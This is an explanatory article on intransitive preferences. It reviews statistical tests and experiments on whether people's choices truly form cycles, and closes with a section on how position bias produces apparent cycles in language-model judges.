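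In their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening them. They used Tversky's gambles with the payoffs adjusted for inflation, a second set in which every gamble had the same expected value, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Each student made 20 choices per pair in each set. Only two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation of the triangle inequalities, both from the same student. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce two or three. They also found four significant violations in 107 further data sets that pooled the choices of many people, which is no more than chance would produce.

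A result like this is only convincing if the test could have detected cycles. A simulation checked this by picking 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from those that no mixture can produce, then generating 20 choices per pair. The test rejected the mixture 76.6% of the time. That is good average power, but many of these random sets would look nothing like the choices of a person who is usually consistent and occasionally cyclic, so the power to detect a realistic cycle could be much lower.

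Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) review later analyses that interpret some of the same data differently. These analyses used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data instead of only testing whether to reject one of them. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants, and against the triangle inequalities for three. In four replications of Tversky's study, there was strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter of participants.

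Ranyard and colleagues also point out that for five of Tversky's participants, a model that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and one that violates it both fit the choices well. A good fit to a transitive model is therefore only weak evidence that these five had transitive preferences.

### Measuring error by asking twice

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, believes that more choices of the same kind won't settle the matter, because both tests use only the percentage of times a person chooses each option. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) explains and applies the true-and-error model, which also uses how often particular answers occur together.

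Suppose a person chooses between X and Y twice in a short session, with other questions in between. Birnbaum assumes that their true preference stays the same during the session, and that each answer has a probability e of being an error. The person might misread the question, for instance, or press the wrong button. Their two answers differ only if exactly one of them is an error. The probability that the first is wrong and the second right is e(1 − e), and the reverse is equally likely, so

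P(different answers) = 2e(1 − e).

This is the same whether the person truly prefers X or Y. If someone's answers differ in 18% of sessions, their error rate is 0.1, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. (An error rate of 0.9 would give the same figure, but then the person would nearly always report the opposite of what they prefer.)

Knowing e, we can work out how often the person truly preferred X. If p is the share of sessions in which they did, they can choose X by preferring it and answering correctly, or by preferring Y and making an error:

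P(X) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If they choose X 74% of the time and the error rate e is 0.1, then p is 0.8, meaning they truly preferred X in 80% of sessions and Y in 20%. From the 74% alone, we couldn't tell whether they changed their mind between sessions or had one preference and made many errors.

Someone whose answers differ more than half the time is not just making random errors, because the probability of different answers under random error, 2e(1 − e), is never more than ½. Birnbaum swapped the positions of the two options between presentations, so a person who pressed the same button every time would give different answers every time. A strong position bias would be obvious, but a weak one could look like random error.

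A cycle involves three choices: X or Y, Y or Z, and Z or X. There are eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles. Asking each question twice gives 64 possible combinations of patterns. Birnbaum finds the three error rates and the probabilities of the eight true patterns that best fit how often each combination occurred. He then fits the model again with the probabilities of the two cyclic patterns set to zero. If the fit becomes significantly worse, he concludes that the person truly had cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

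The method works because errors rarely produce the same cycle twice. Suppose the error rate is 10% on every pair. Someone who truly ranks X above Y and Y above Z will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X about 8% of the time, since this takes two correct answers and one error. They will give this pattern twice in one session less than 1% of the time. Someone whose true preferences form this cycle will give it twice in about 53% of sessions.

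### What choice percentages cannot show

Birnbaum argues that the triangle inequality can mislead in both directions. He shows that a consistent person can violate it, using the percentages from the story of Bob's adviser: 90% for X over Y, 90% for Y over Z and 30% for Z over X. A person with the single ranking X, Y, Z would produce these percentages by making errors 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the last. It would be a little odd to make the most errors on the two options furthest apart in the ranking, but it is possible. So Bob's adviser may just have found one choice harder than the others.

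Birnbaum's other example is a bigger problem for the triangle inequality. In it, a person has the cycle X > Y > Z > X a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and the ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time. Because the two cycles cancel out, the person chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z two-thirds of the time each, which satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. A second person who follows the ranking X, Y, Z two-thirds of the time and Z, Y, X the rest would produce exactly the same percentages without ever having a cyclic preference. No test that uses only percentages can tell these two people apart, however many choices they make. A test that looks for repeated patterns can distinguish them, because only the first person will often repeat a whole cycle within a session.

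Birnbaum analysed the choices of 22 students, who each completed 30 short sessions. In one set of gambles, X offers equal chances of $15, $15 and $3, Y pays $10 for certain, and Z offers equal chances of $27, $5 and $5. There were three similar sets, and each pair of gambles appeared twice per session. There was significant evidence that seven students had truly cyclic preferences at least some of the time. One of them had the same cyclic pattern in an estimated 95% of cases.

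Student 20 began with mostly transitive answers to this set, but in the last eight sessions repeated the same cycle perfectly in all four sets of gambles. Over the whole experiment, the three choice probabilities add up to between 1.52 and 1.78, depending on the set, so the triangle inequality doesn't reveal the cycle. Although the cycle is clear enough in the last eight sessions without any model, the estimated share of cycles over the whole experiment, 34%, is less reliable because the true-and-error model didn't fit this student well either.

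The two sides also disagree about whether a person's choices are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues treat the 20 choices per pair as independent draws from one fixed distribution, as if the person picked a ranking afresh for every question. Birnbaum thinks preferences last for a while and drift slowly. If so, a person's answers should differ more between sessions that are further apart. He found this tendency in 21 of the 22 students, and it was significant in 15.

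According to Birnbaum, Cha and colleagues replied in 2013 that independence was an acceptable assumption for Regenwetter and colleagues' data, and that true-and-error models either make the same assumption or become untestable. Birnbaum answered that his model requires independent errors but not independent choices, and that its fit to the 64 combinations tests this requirement.

Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) acknowledged that a mixture containing cyclic preferences might fit the same data, but argued for choosing a simpler model without cycles if it fits as well. This is a good reason not to assume hidden cycles when someone's percentages look consistent. But the argument doesn't apply to a person who keeps repeating a whole cycle, because the simpler model doesn't fit the pattern of their answers.

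Suppose a person picks a new consistent ranking for every question. The probabilities of the three choices in a cycle then add up to at most 2, and the chance of making all three is greatest when each has a probability of two-thirds. The person would therefore make all three choices on both presentations with a probability of at most (⅔)⁶, or about 9%. Student 20's last eight sessions can't plausibly come from such a person, and neither can the answers of the student with the 95% estimate. Errors and a fixed preference for one position on the screen can't explain them either. The remaining alternative to a genuine cycle is an unstated feature, such as the regret a student expects to feel at missing a particular prize.

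It is much less clear how common such people are. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, reanalyzed a study in which 100 people answered questions about 11 sets of gambles twice. In the set with the most cycles, 26 people gave the same cycle both times, and he estimated that 51% truly had that cyclic preference. But the model fitted this set badly. Participants ranked the three gambles between the two rounds, and the number giving that cycle fell from 59 to 39, so the ranking task may have changed some people's preferences. When Birnbaum used the same amounts in dollars instead of pounds with his 22 students, his estimate for that cycle was only 2%. The 51% estimate is therefore weak evidence about people in general.

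### Two studies of the brain

The choice of test also matters to neuroscientists who look for the causes of cyclic preferences in the brain. In 2010, Kalenscher and colleagues scanned 30 people as they chose between lotteries like Tversky's, 20 times per pair. To compare people with transitive and intransitive preferences, they separated them with their own index, which classified 18 people as intransitive.

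*Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015), a commentary with the same title as the original paper, reclassified every participant using Bayes factors. Brown and colleagues compared a mixture of orderings, a single ranking with errors (their interpretation of weak stochastic transitivity), and several models that allow cycles.

| Best explanation of the choices | Participants | Of these, intransitive by the original index |
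|---|---|---|
| Mixture of orderings | 6 | 3 |
| Single ranking with errors | 8 | 0 |
| A model that allows cycles | 7 | 6 |
| Not enough evidence | 9 | 9 |

Half of the people in the original "intransitive" group thus moved to the undecided group, and three moved to a transitive one. The index was also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Participant 5 scored 0.30 and barely counted as intransitive, but the evidence against both transitive models was overwhelming. Participant 24 scored 0.42, well above the cut-off, but a mixture of orderings explained the choices best. Any difference between the brain scans of the two original groups could therefore reflect only how much people's choices varied, not whether their preferences were cyclic.

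The new classification leaves open the possibility that some participants had real cycles. For two of the nine undecided participants, numbers 13 and 16, the Bayes factors are strongly against both transitive models, and only the choice of a better model remains open. Together with the six in the third row whom the index had also flagged, this makes eight of the 30 people whose choices neither transitive model explains well. That is less than half the original number, but more than Regenwetter and colleagues found in their own experiment. Brown and colleagues recommend comparing only the scans of people with a clear best model, and looking separately for signs of changing preferences and of errors in responding.

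Evidence from brain damage illustrates the difference between unstable and cyclic preferences. The ventromedial frontal lobe, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, is active when people judge how much something is worth to them. Earlier studies found that people with damage there make more cyclic choices than healthy people. The damage might have removed their ability to choose by value, or it might only have made their judgments of value less steady.

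In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested whether inconsistent choices came from real cycles or from error and changing preferences. They studied 13 people with this damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate and between gambles. In each category, pairs drawn from five items came up 15 times each, to test the triangle inequalities. Pairs drawn from 10 or 11 other items came up only once, to count inconsistent choices as earlier studies had done.

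The single choices gave much the same result as before. About 9.9% of the choices made by people with ventromedial damage went against their own overall ranking, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. The repeated choices, however, showed no significant violation of the triangle inequalities in any of the 39 tests on people with ventromedial damage. The few significant violations came from four healthy people and one person with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe.

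The test is not easy to pass. Yu and colleagues note that only 5% of all possible sets of choice percentages satisfy the triangle inequalities for five items. They also fitted a model of decision-making in which evidence for each option builds up over time with some random variation. The variation was greater in people with ventromedial damage than in either of the other groups, and no other parameter differed. People with this damage were also quicker than healthy people when choosing the item they usually liked less, which greater random variation would produce.

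Yu and colleagues describe these preferences as transitive "without exception", but a test of percentages cannot establish that. Birnbaum's person with two opposite cycles would also pass, and with only 15 choices per pair, the test could miss weak cycles. Still, there is no particular reason to expect brain damage to cause opposite cycles that cancel out, while greater variability explains both the inconsistent single choices and the quicker responses.

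## When does the pair on offer change how people value each option?

One of Birnbaum's students kept repeating the same cycle, which no fixed set of values for the gambles could produce. The value this student places on a gamble must therefore depend on the gamble it is paired with.

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people compare options attribute by attribute (chance against chance, prize against prize) without working out what either option is worth as a whole. The other is that people learn something from the other option, such as whether an unfamiliar figure is high or low. Telling people everything relevant about the options should remove a cycle that comes from guessing about unfamiliar figures, but not one that comes from comparing attributes.

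### Ignoring small differences

The simplest rule that produces a cycle is the lexicographic semiorder, which Tversky had in mind when he designed his five gambles. The chooser first compares the options on the attribute that matters most to her. If they differ by more than a threshold, she takes the one that is better on that attribute. Otherwise, she ignores the difference and decides by the next most important attribute.

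Suppose the chance of winning matters most to her and her threshold is 2/24. Three of Tversky's gambles then form a cycle: a (7/24 chance of $5.00), c (9/24 chance of $4.50) and e (11/24 chance of $4.00).

| Pair | Difference in chance | She decides by | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 2/24 | payoff | a |
| c and e | 2/24 | payoff | c |
| e and a | 4/24 | chance | e |

Tversky's participant 1 usually made these three choices. But the cycle depends on the threshold. If it is 4/24 or more, the chooser always takes the higher payoff, and if it is below 1/24, she always takes the better chance. Her choices are transitive in both cases. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and later replications in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020), and found that many of the transitive participants could have been following a rule that uses only one attribute.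 So transitive choices don't show that a person has worked out a value for each gamble.

### Adding up the advantages

Tversky's other model, the additive-difference model, uses all the information. The chooser works out how much better or worse x is than y on each attribute, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results:

D(x, y) = Σ fᵢ( uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) ).

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of x on attribute i, and fᵢ turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage or a disadvantage. She chooses x if D is positive, which is how Baumann's Fred chose his lunch.

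Whether the choices can cycle depends on the functions fᵢ. If each one multiplies the difference by a constant kᵢ, the sum splits into Σkᵢuᵢ(x) − Σkᵢuᵢ(y). Each option then has its own total, so the choices must be transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only way to guarantee transitivity. With two attributes, the functions can also be curved if they have the same shape, meaning that f₁(h) = f₂(th) for some positive t.

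In Tversky's gambles, cycles can appear if the weight given to a difference in the chance of winning grows faster than the difference itself. For example, every 25 cents of payoff might count for 1 point, and a difference of n/24 in the chance of winning for 0.4 × n² points.

| Choice | Payoff points | Chance points | D | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over c | +2 | −1.6 | +0.4 | 60% |
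| c over e | +2 | −1.6 | +0.4 | 60% |
| e over a | −4 | +6.4 | +2.4 | 92% |

The last column uses the logistic formula that Ranyard and colleagues adopt, P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−D)). The three frequencies add up to 2.12, so this chooser also violates the triangle inequality.

The two models make different predictions about trade-offs. If we raised the payoff of gamble a to $50, someone adding up advantages would switch to a, but someone following the lexicographic semiorder would still choose e, because she stops comparing once she sees a large difference in the chance of winning.

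Tversky's original gambles don't distinguish the models as clearly. As the gambles get further apart, the semiorder with a fixed threshold predicts a sudden switch from the higher payoff to the better chance of winning, while the additive-difference model predicts a gradual one. But if a person's threshold varies from one choice to the next, as in Ranyard and colleagues' 2024 model, the semiorder also predicts a gradual switch.

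Two studies give more direct evidence that people compare attributes. In a 1977 replication of Tversky's experiment, Henry Montgomery asked people to think aloud, and one participant explained a choice by saying that the fall in the chance of winning did not match the rise in the payoff. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) cites an eye-tracking study by Noguchi and Stewart, who found that people repeatedly compare two options on one attribute at a time. But Ranyard and colleagues note that people in such studies also consider each gamble as a whole, so comparing attributes is probably only one of several methods people use.

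### Discounting the weaker value

*Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) proposes a third rule, called selective integration. Under this rule, a person considers one attribute at a time and adds each option's value on that attribute to the option's running total, but first multiplies the lower value by 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1.

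Consider three options with the same total.

| Option | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose w is 0.5. Against B, A has the higher value on attributes 1 and 3, so A scores 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 and B scores 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin.

The researchers tested this on 28 people, who saw nine pairs of bars in quick succession and then judged whether the left or right bars were taller on average. More accurate choices earned more money. In some trials the averages were equal, but one side had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. People chose that side 61% to 63% of the time in each of the three comparisons that make up a cycle. The effect remained when the bars appeared at a slower rate of one pair per second, so haste was not the only cause.

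Counting which side had the taller bar more often would give the same result. But selective integration also predicts that people will favour the side whose bars vary more, and they did. If one side has bars of 5 and 5 and the other has 9 and 1, each side has the taller bar once, so counting gives a tie. With w at 0.5, selective integration gives the steady side 7.5 and the variable side 9.5, because halving the 1 removes only 0.5, while halving a 5 removes 2.5.

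These choices don't establish a cycle in any one person, because participants saw each pair only once. In another experiment, 21 people chose repeatedly between the same three job candidates, whose qualities appeared as bars. Eleven of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three violated the triangle inequality. Tsetsos and colleagues argue that the triangle inequality is too strict a test here, because random variation can hide a real effect. That may be true, but the other eight could also have used a mixture of orderings.

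Selective integration can make people more accurate even though it discards information, because adding up the values may itself be unreliable. The better option usually has the higher value on most attributes, so discounting the lower values tends to widen the gap between the two totals. Errors in the adding are then less likely to reverse the result. In the researchers' simulations, the best value of w was zero when there were no such errors and rose as the errors increased. People whose choices suggested more of these errors also discounted the lower values more. The cycles appear between options with equal averages, where neither choice is better and discounting therefore doesn't reduce accuracy.

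All of this concerns judgements with a correct answer, presented too quickly for careful thought. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) avoids fast sequences by showing all the information for a choice on one screen. Using the statistical method of Regenwetter and colleagues, the researchers still found violations of transitivity, but people were much more likely to choose transitively when the layout made it easier to consider each option as a whole. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports that the same information produced more violations when grouped by attribute than when grouped by option. This is good evidence that comparing attributes causes some of the cycles, because the researchers changed how easy that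 comparison was without changing the options.

### Choosing the likelier winner

A person can also have cyclic preferences because of what she wants. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely sums. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, so each pays 5 on average. Independent draws from any two of them have nine equally likely combinations.

- A beats B in five of the nine: 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all three.
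- B beats C in five: 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all three.
- C beats A in five: 3 beats 2, while 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4.

Someone who wants the lottery more likely to pay the higher amount will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. She never makes a mistake or changes her mind. In each pair, the lottery she prefers pays more only five times in nine, but she chooses it every time, so the probabilities of these three choices add up to 3, the largest total possible.

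The mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described this paradox in 1959. It is an extreme case of the additive-difference model, because winning by 1 counts as much as winning by 8. The best lottery also changes when all three are available. If we draw from all three at once, A and B each pay the highest sum in 10 of the 27 combinations and C in 7, although C beats A when we draw from just those two.

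Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give an example in which this aim makes sense. A fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most, so brokers competing for the reward have no reason to care about the margin. Most people choosing a lottery for themselves do care how much they win, so the paradox alone doesn't show that their preferences are cyclic.

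### An experiment with lotteries

Butler and Pogrebna started from the paradox to design lotteries that might produce cycles in ordinary choices, where people aren't rewarded for picking the likelier winner. This is the study of 100 students that Birnbaum later reanalyzed. One of its 11 sets of lotteries was a control based on earlier research. In each of two rounds, separated by an unrelated task, the students chose from every pair and then ranked the three lotteries in each set. Each student played out one randomly selected decision for real money.

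In the ten main sets, 26.5% of the students' patterns were cycles, compared with 6% in the control set. That is only slightly above the 25% that coin-flipping would produce, so the repeated answers are more informative. The 100 students gave the same three answers in both rounds in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cycles. Coin-flipping would have produced about 125 repeated patterns, including about 31 cycles. The students who changed their answers least often had more cycles than the others.

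The strongest result came from a set of three lotteries that had already produced many cycles in a pilot study: X (£15, £15 or £3), Y (£10 for certain) and Z (£27, £5 or £5). Birnbaum later used the same lotteries with dollar amounts. The most common pattern was Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, which 59 students gave in the first round. If the students had each picked a new consistent ranking for every question, we would expect at most about 30 of them to give this pattern.

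But choosing the likelier winner would have produced the opposite cycle, because X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. Across the ten main sets, cycles that ran opposite to this rule's prediction outnumbered cycles that matched it by 19 to 7. Butler and Pogrebna had expected the two tendencies to compete, because similar lotteries had produced the opposite pattern before. The paradox helped them find lotteries that lead to cycles, but it does not explain most of those cycles.

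Attention might explain two of the three choices. Butler and Pogrebna cite an eye-tracking study in which people looked more at the prizes when one option was certain, and more at the probabilities when both were risky. The £27 prize would then stand out when the alternative is Y, and the low chance of winning it would stand out when the alternative is X. But attention doesn't explain why most students took a certain £10 over X, since looking more at the prizes should favour X, which has the larger one.

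The rankings allow another test. If people choose by a mixture of orderings, they can't rank Y first more often than they choose Y over Z, because any ranking with Y at the top also has Y above Z. In this set, students chose Y over Z only 35.5% of the time but ranked Y first 48.5% of the time. Butler and Pogrebna conclude that the students' preferences were intransitive. But adding a third lottery may change how people see the other two. In 97 of the 129 cases where a student chose Z over Y, they ranked Y above Z when X was included. So the test rules out a single mixture of orderings that produces both the choices and the rankings, but it doesn't by itself show that the pairwise preferences were cyclic.

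Small changes to the lotteries also greatly reduced the number of cycles. In a similar set, where X had a minimum of £5, Z had a minimum of £3, and Z's top prize rose to £30, the number fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. Birnbaum's estimates for the original set also differed widely between groups of students, so no single figure can be taken as the share of people who have cyclic preferences.

### When the alternative provides information

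If people don't know what an attribute is worth, seeing the other option can help them judge it. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, illustrate this with two applicants for a job that requires a fictitious programming language. One has better grades and has written 10 programs in the language, while the other has written 70. When people see each applicant alone, they can't tell whether 10 programs is a lot, so they offer the first applicant a higher salary, but when they see both, they offer the second more.

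In 2014, Sher and McKenzie tested whether such guesses could account for the reversal. They asked people who had seen one or both applicants how much experience was typical, then gave these estimates to other people, each of whom judged only one applicant. This reproduced the reversal. None of the new judges had seen both applicants, so their beliefs about typical experience must have produced it.

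The same kind of guess can produce a cycle. Suppose a shopper is choosing between amplifiers with an unfamiliar quality rating. Amplifier A costs £100 and has a rating of 10, B costs £120 and has a rating of 20, and C costs £140 and has a rating of 30. She assumes that whichever two ratings she is comparing are typical of a poor amplifier and a good one, and she would pay £30 more for the good one.

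| Pair | Extra price | What the better rating seems worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | £20 | £30 | B |
| B and C | £20 | £30 | C |
| A and C | £40 | £30 | A |

She prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, but her preferences are transitive given what she believes at the time. In the first two rows she thinks each point is worth £3, so she would rank the amplifiers C, B, A. In the last row she thinks a point is worth £1.50, so she would rank them A, B, C. The cycle would disappear if someone told her what a point was really worth. It should also disappear if she remembered all three amplifiers, since she would no longer have to judge the ratings from one pair at a time.

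Johannes Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie developed this argument in *Transitivity in Context* (2015). Their participants did not know how an attribute varied across the market, and the pair on offer gave them a clue. According to Butler and Pogrebna, the paper demonstrates that people with entirely transitive preferences can violate the triangle inequalities, and its experiment found clear violations. This is consistent with the proof that a mixture of orderings always satisfies the inequalities, because the proof assumes that a person draws from the same mixture whichever pair she sees. Here, the pair affects which ranking she uses.

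This explanation fits Tversky's gambles much less well. Ranyard and colleagues point out that, unlike the participants in Müller-Trede's study, those in Tversky's experiment and its replications had full information about the gambles. They may have misjudged the discs, but they didn't need to use the other gamble to infer what a dollar was worth.

Missing information can have a similar effect. *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* finds that people give more weight to an attribute when they know its value for every option. This could cause a cycle. Suppose a buyer knows the battery life and camera quality of phone A, the camera quality and weight of phone B, and the weight and battery life of phone C. Any two phones share only one known attribute. If A has a better camera than B, B is lighter than C, and C has a longer battery life than A, a buyer who decides by the shared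 attribute will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. She may be comparing only what is easy to compare, or she may be guessing the missing values. Filling in those values would let her compare all three attributes in every pair.

### Can it be rational to change your mind because of the alternatives?

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) argues that an additional option can be useful information even when people know exactly what every attribute means. It considers cases where a third option reverses someone's preference between the first two. For example, one gamble offers an 83% chance of $12 and another a 67% chance of $15. Both are worth about $10 on average, so it is hard to choose between them. Adding a 78% chance of $10 makes the first gamble more popular, because the first beats the new gamble on both chance and prize.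 Adding a 62% chance of $13 makes the second gamble more popular for the same reason.

Howes and colleagues assume that people can only estimate what a gamble is worth, but can also see, with some errors, which of two chances or two prizes is larger. These comparisons contain information that the estimates miss. A gamble that clearly beats another is more likely to be good than one not known to beat anything. A chooser who uses both the comparisons and the estimates will sometimes reverse a preference between two gambles when a third is added. In their model, this chooser earns more on average than one who uses the estimates alone. If people could calculate the value of each gamble exactly, adding a third would give them no new information about the first two.

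So valuing an option differently because of the alternatives need not be a mistake. Howes and colleagues explain what happens when a third option appears, but not why choices between pairs would form a cycle. Their argument supports the general idea behind the shopper's behaviour, but it doesn't show that any particular cycle earns people more. Tsetsos and colleagues come closer to showing that, because in their simulations the habit that improves accuracy also produces cycles between pairs.

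### A predicted cycle that failed to appear

Showing that people have cyclic preferences is much harder than thinking of a way of comparing options that would produce them. In *Risky Decision Making* (2016), Birnbaum and colleagues used three gambles to test whether people compare options in one such plausible way.

| Gamble | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12 |
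| B | 90% chance of $96, 10% chance of $12 |
| C | 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12 |

A is better than B because it replaces some of the chance of $12 with a chance of $14. B is better than C because it has $96 in place of $90. So A must also be better than C, but many undergraduates choose C over A, possibly because C lists two large prizes and A lists two small ones.

Birnbaum and two colleagues suggested in 1999 that people might simplify, or edit, the easier choices. A and B have the same 90% chance of $96, so people could cancel that part and notice that the rest of A is better than the rest of B. They could cancel most of B and C in the same way. If they then failed to see that A was better than C, they would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

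The 2016 study used the true-and-error model to look for people who really had this cycle, and found few if any. Choices of the inferior gamble became less common as the experiment went on, which suggests that people learned to recognise it. The study shows that one very common, surprising choice is not enough to establish a cycle. It doesn't count against lexicographic semiorders or selective integration, since it tested neither.

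### Context and genuine cycles

Every genuine cycle depends on context, since the context for each option includes the alternative it is paired with. Context dependence therefore can't distinguish genuine cycles from apparent ones. *Do intransitive choices reflect genuinely context-dependent preferences?* uses a better distinction, between people who really do compare options attribute by attribute and people who have a consistent ranking but make errors.

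Someone who follows a lexicographic semiorder on Tversky's gambles has a genuine cycle in her preferences. She knows the chances and prizes, and she applies the same rule every time. The pair matters because it determines which differences are large enough for her to notice. We could remove the cycle by including the alternative in each gamble's description, but this would add nothing about the gamble that she had not already taken into account.

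The shopper with the amplifiers also really values them differently depending on the pair, and anyone trying to predict her choices would need to know that. But her cycle isn't genuine, because it depends on an unstated feature, how good she assumes each rating to be. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by explaining the unfamiliar attribute and offering the same pairs again.

Layout makes the distinction between real and apparent intransitivity less clear. Unlike a tendency to choose whatever comes second, grouping information by attribute doesn't favour any particular option. It encourages people to compare options in a way that can produce a cycle, but they are still responding to the attributes. A person whose cycle disappears under another layout may have two ways of comparing the same options, only one of which gives a consistent ranking. An experiment that used a single layout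 would have found only one of these ways.

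## How many model cycles come from the format of the question?

In experiments on people, layout affects choices by changing how people compare the options. Language models often choose an option simply because it comes first, or because of a label or phrasing that has nothing to do with the option itself. No study gives a single figure for how many of their cycles this explains. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to judge other models' answers. Asking for each judgement with the answers in both orders, instead of in one order picked at random, removed between 17% and 44% of the intransitive results. The remaining intransitive results are harder to interpret because asking in both orders has side effects.

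### How position bias makes a cycle

Suppose a model gives option 1 a value of 0, option 2 a value of 0.8 and option 3 a value of 1.5, so that its true ranking is 3, 2, 1. Suppose also that whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 1, and that the experimenter always puts the lower-numbered option first.

| Order of the options | Total for the first | Total for the second | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
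| 1, then 2 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2, then 3 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1, then 3 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 1.5 | 3 |

The model chooses 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1 because the bonus is large enough to reverse the two close comparisons but not the wide one.

A bonus above 1.5 would remove the cycle but make the results worse. The first option would always win, so the choices would form the ranking 1, 2, 3, which is transitive but exactly backwards. An experimenter who always used the same order would find no cycles and might conclude that the model had very consistent preferences. If the experimenter randomized the order of each pair, the same model would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, the same rate as choosing by coin flip.

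The triangle inequality doesn't reliably detect this format artefact. If we turn the totals into probabilities with the usual formula at temperature 1, the model makes the three choices in the cycle 55%, 57% and 62% of the time. These add up to 1.75, which a mixture of orderings could produce. But at temperature 0.1, they become 88%, 95% and 99%, which add up to 2.83. The sum can exceed 2, the limit for a mixture of orderings, because option 2 gets the bonus against option 3 but not against option 1.

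Some biases can't produce a cycle. If a model favors long descriptions, and option 2 has the longer description in every pair that includes it, the effect is the same as giving option 2 a higher value. Option 2 may then rank too high, but the options still form a ranking. A bias can produce a cycle only if the boost it gives an option changes from pair to pair.

Labels can also affect which option a model chooses. In most experiments the first option is always "A", so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Swapping the options cancels both effects without showing which one was responsible. Researchers can separate them by assigning the labels at random, as Chawla and colleagues do. Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with random tokens and found no meaningful difference in their results, which suggests that the letters were not important there.

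### What averaging over both orders costs

The standard remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. In the example, the model chooses option 1 over option 2 55% of the time when option 1 comes first, but only 14% of the time when it comes second. The average is 35%, which correctly ranks option 2 higher.

This works for a bonus of any size. If the better option's true advantage is d and the bonus is b, its average probability is

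P = ½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

This is above ½ whenever d is above zero. That holds even if the bonus differs from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair.

But the average says much less about how strong a preference is. Here are the averages for the same three options with different bonuses:

| Comparison | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 4 |
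|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 69% | 65% | 51.6% |
| 3 over 2 | 67% | 64% | 51.3% |
| 3 over 1 | 82% | 77% | 53.6% |

The model's values are the same in every column, but someone who saw only the last column would think it was nearly indifferent between the options. A difference in position bias can therefore make two models with identical values seem to differ greatly in how strong their preferences are.

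Buchanan and Foster's method of averaging score gaps avoids this and recovers 0.8, 0.7 and 1.5 exactly. Researchers who can only count answers can do something similar by converting the share in each order to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before averaging. This fails when the bias is very strong. If a model always picks the first option, for example, that option's share is 100% and its log-odds are infinite.

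A researcher needs far fewer answers if exactly half the questions use each order than if the order is random for each question. With a bonus of 4, it takes about 115 answers to put the 53.6% two standard errors away from an even split if the orders are balanced, and about 770 if they are random. Most of the variation in such a model's answers comes from the order, and balancing removes it.

### Cycles among AI judges

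Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judge other models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. For each instruction, each judge compared three models' answers in pairs. The researchers asked about every pair twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities, counting an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

Xu and colleagues' main measure of non-transitivity includes much more than cycles. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible patterns. Thirteen of these fit a ranking, if answers can share a place. The measure counts the other 14 as non-transitive, but only two of them are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

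Averaging can produce this pattern even in a judge whose preferences are transitive. With a bonus of 4, the model in the example averages 51.6% and 51.3% on the two close pairs, which count as ties, and 53.6% on the remaining pair, which counts as a win. The model would count as non-transitive even though its three values form an ordinary ranking.

The researchers also report their results without the tie rule. Exact ties are very rare, so nearly all the remaining cases should be cycles.

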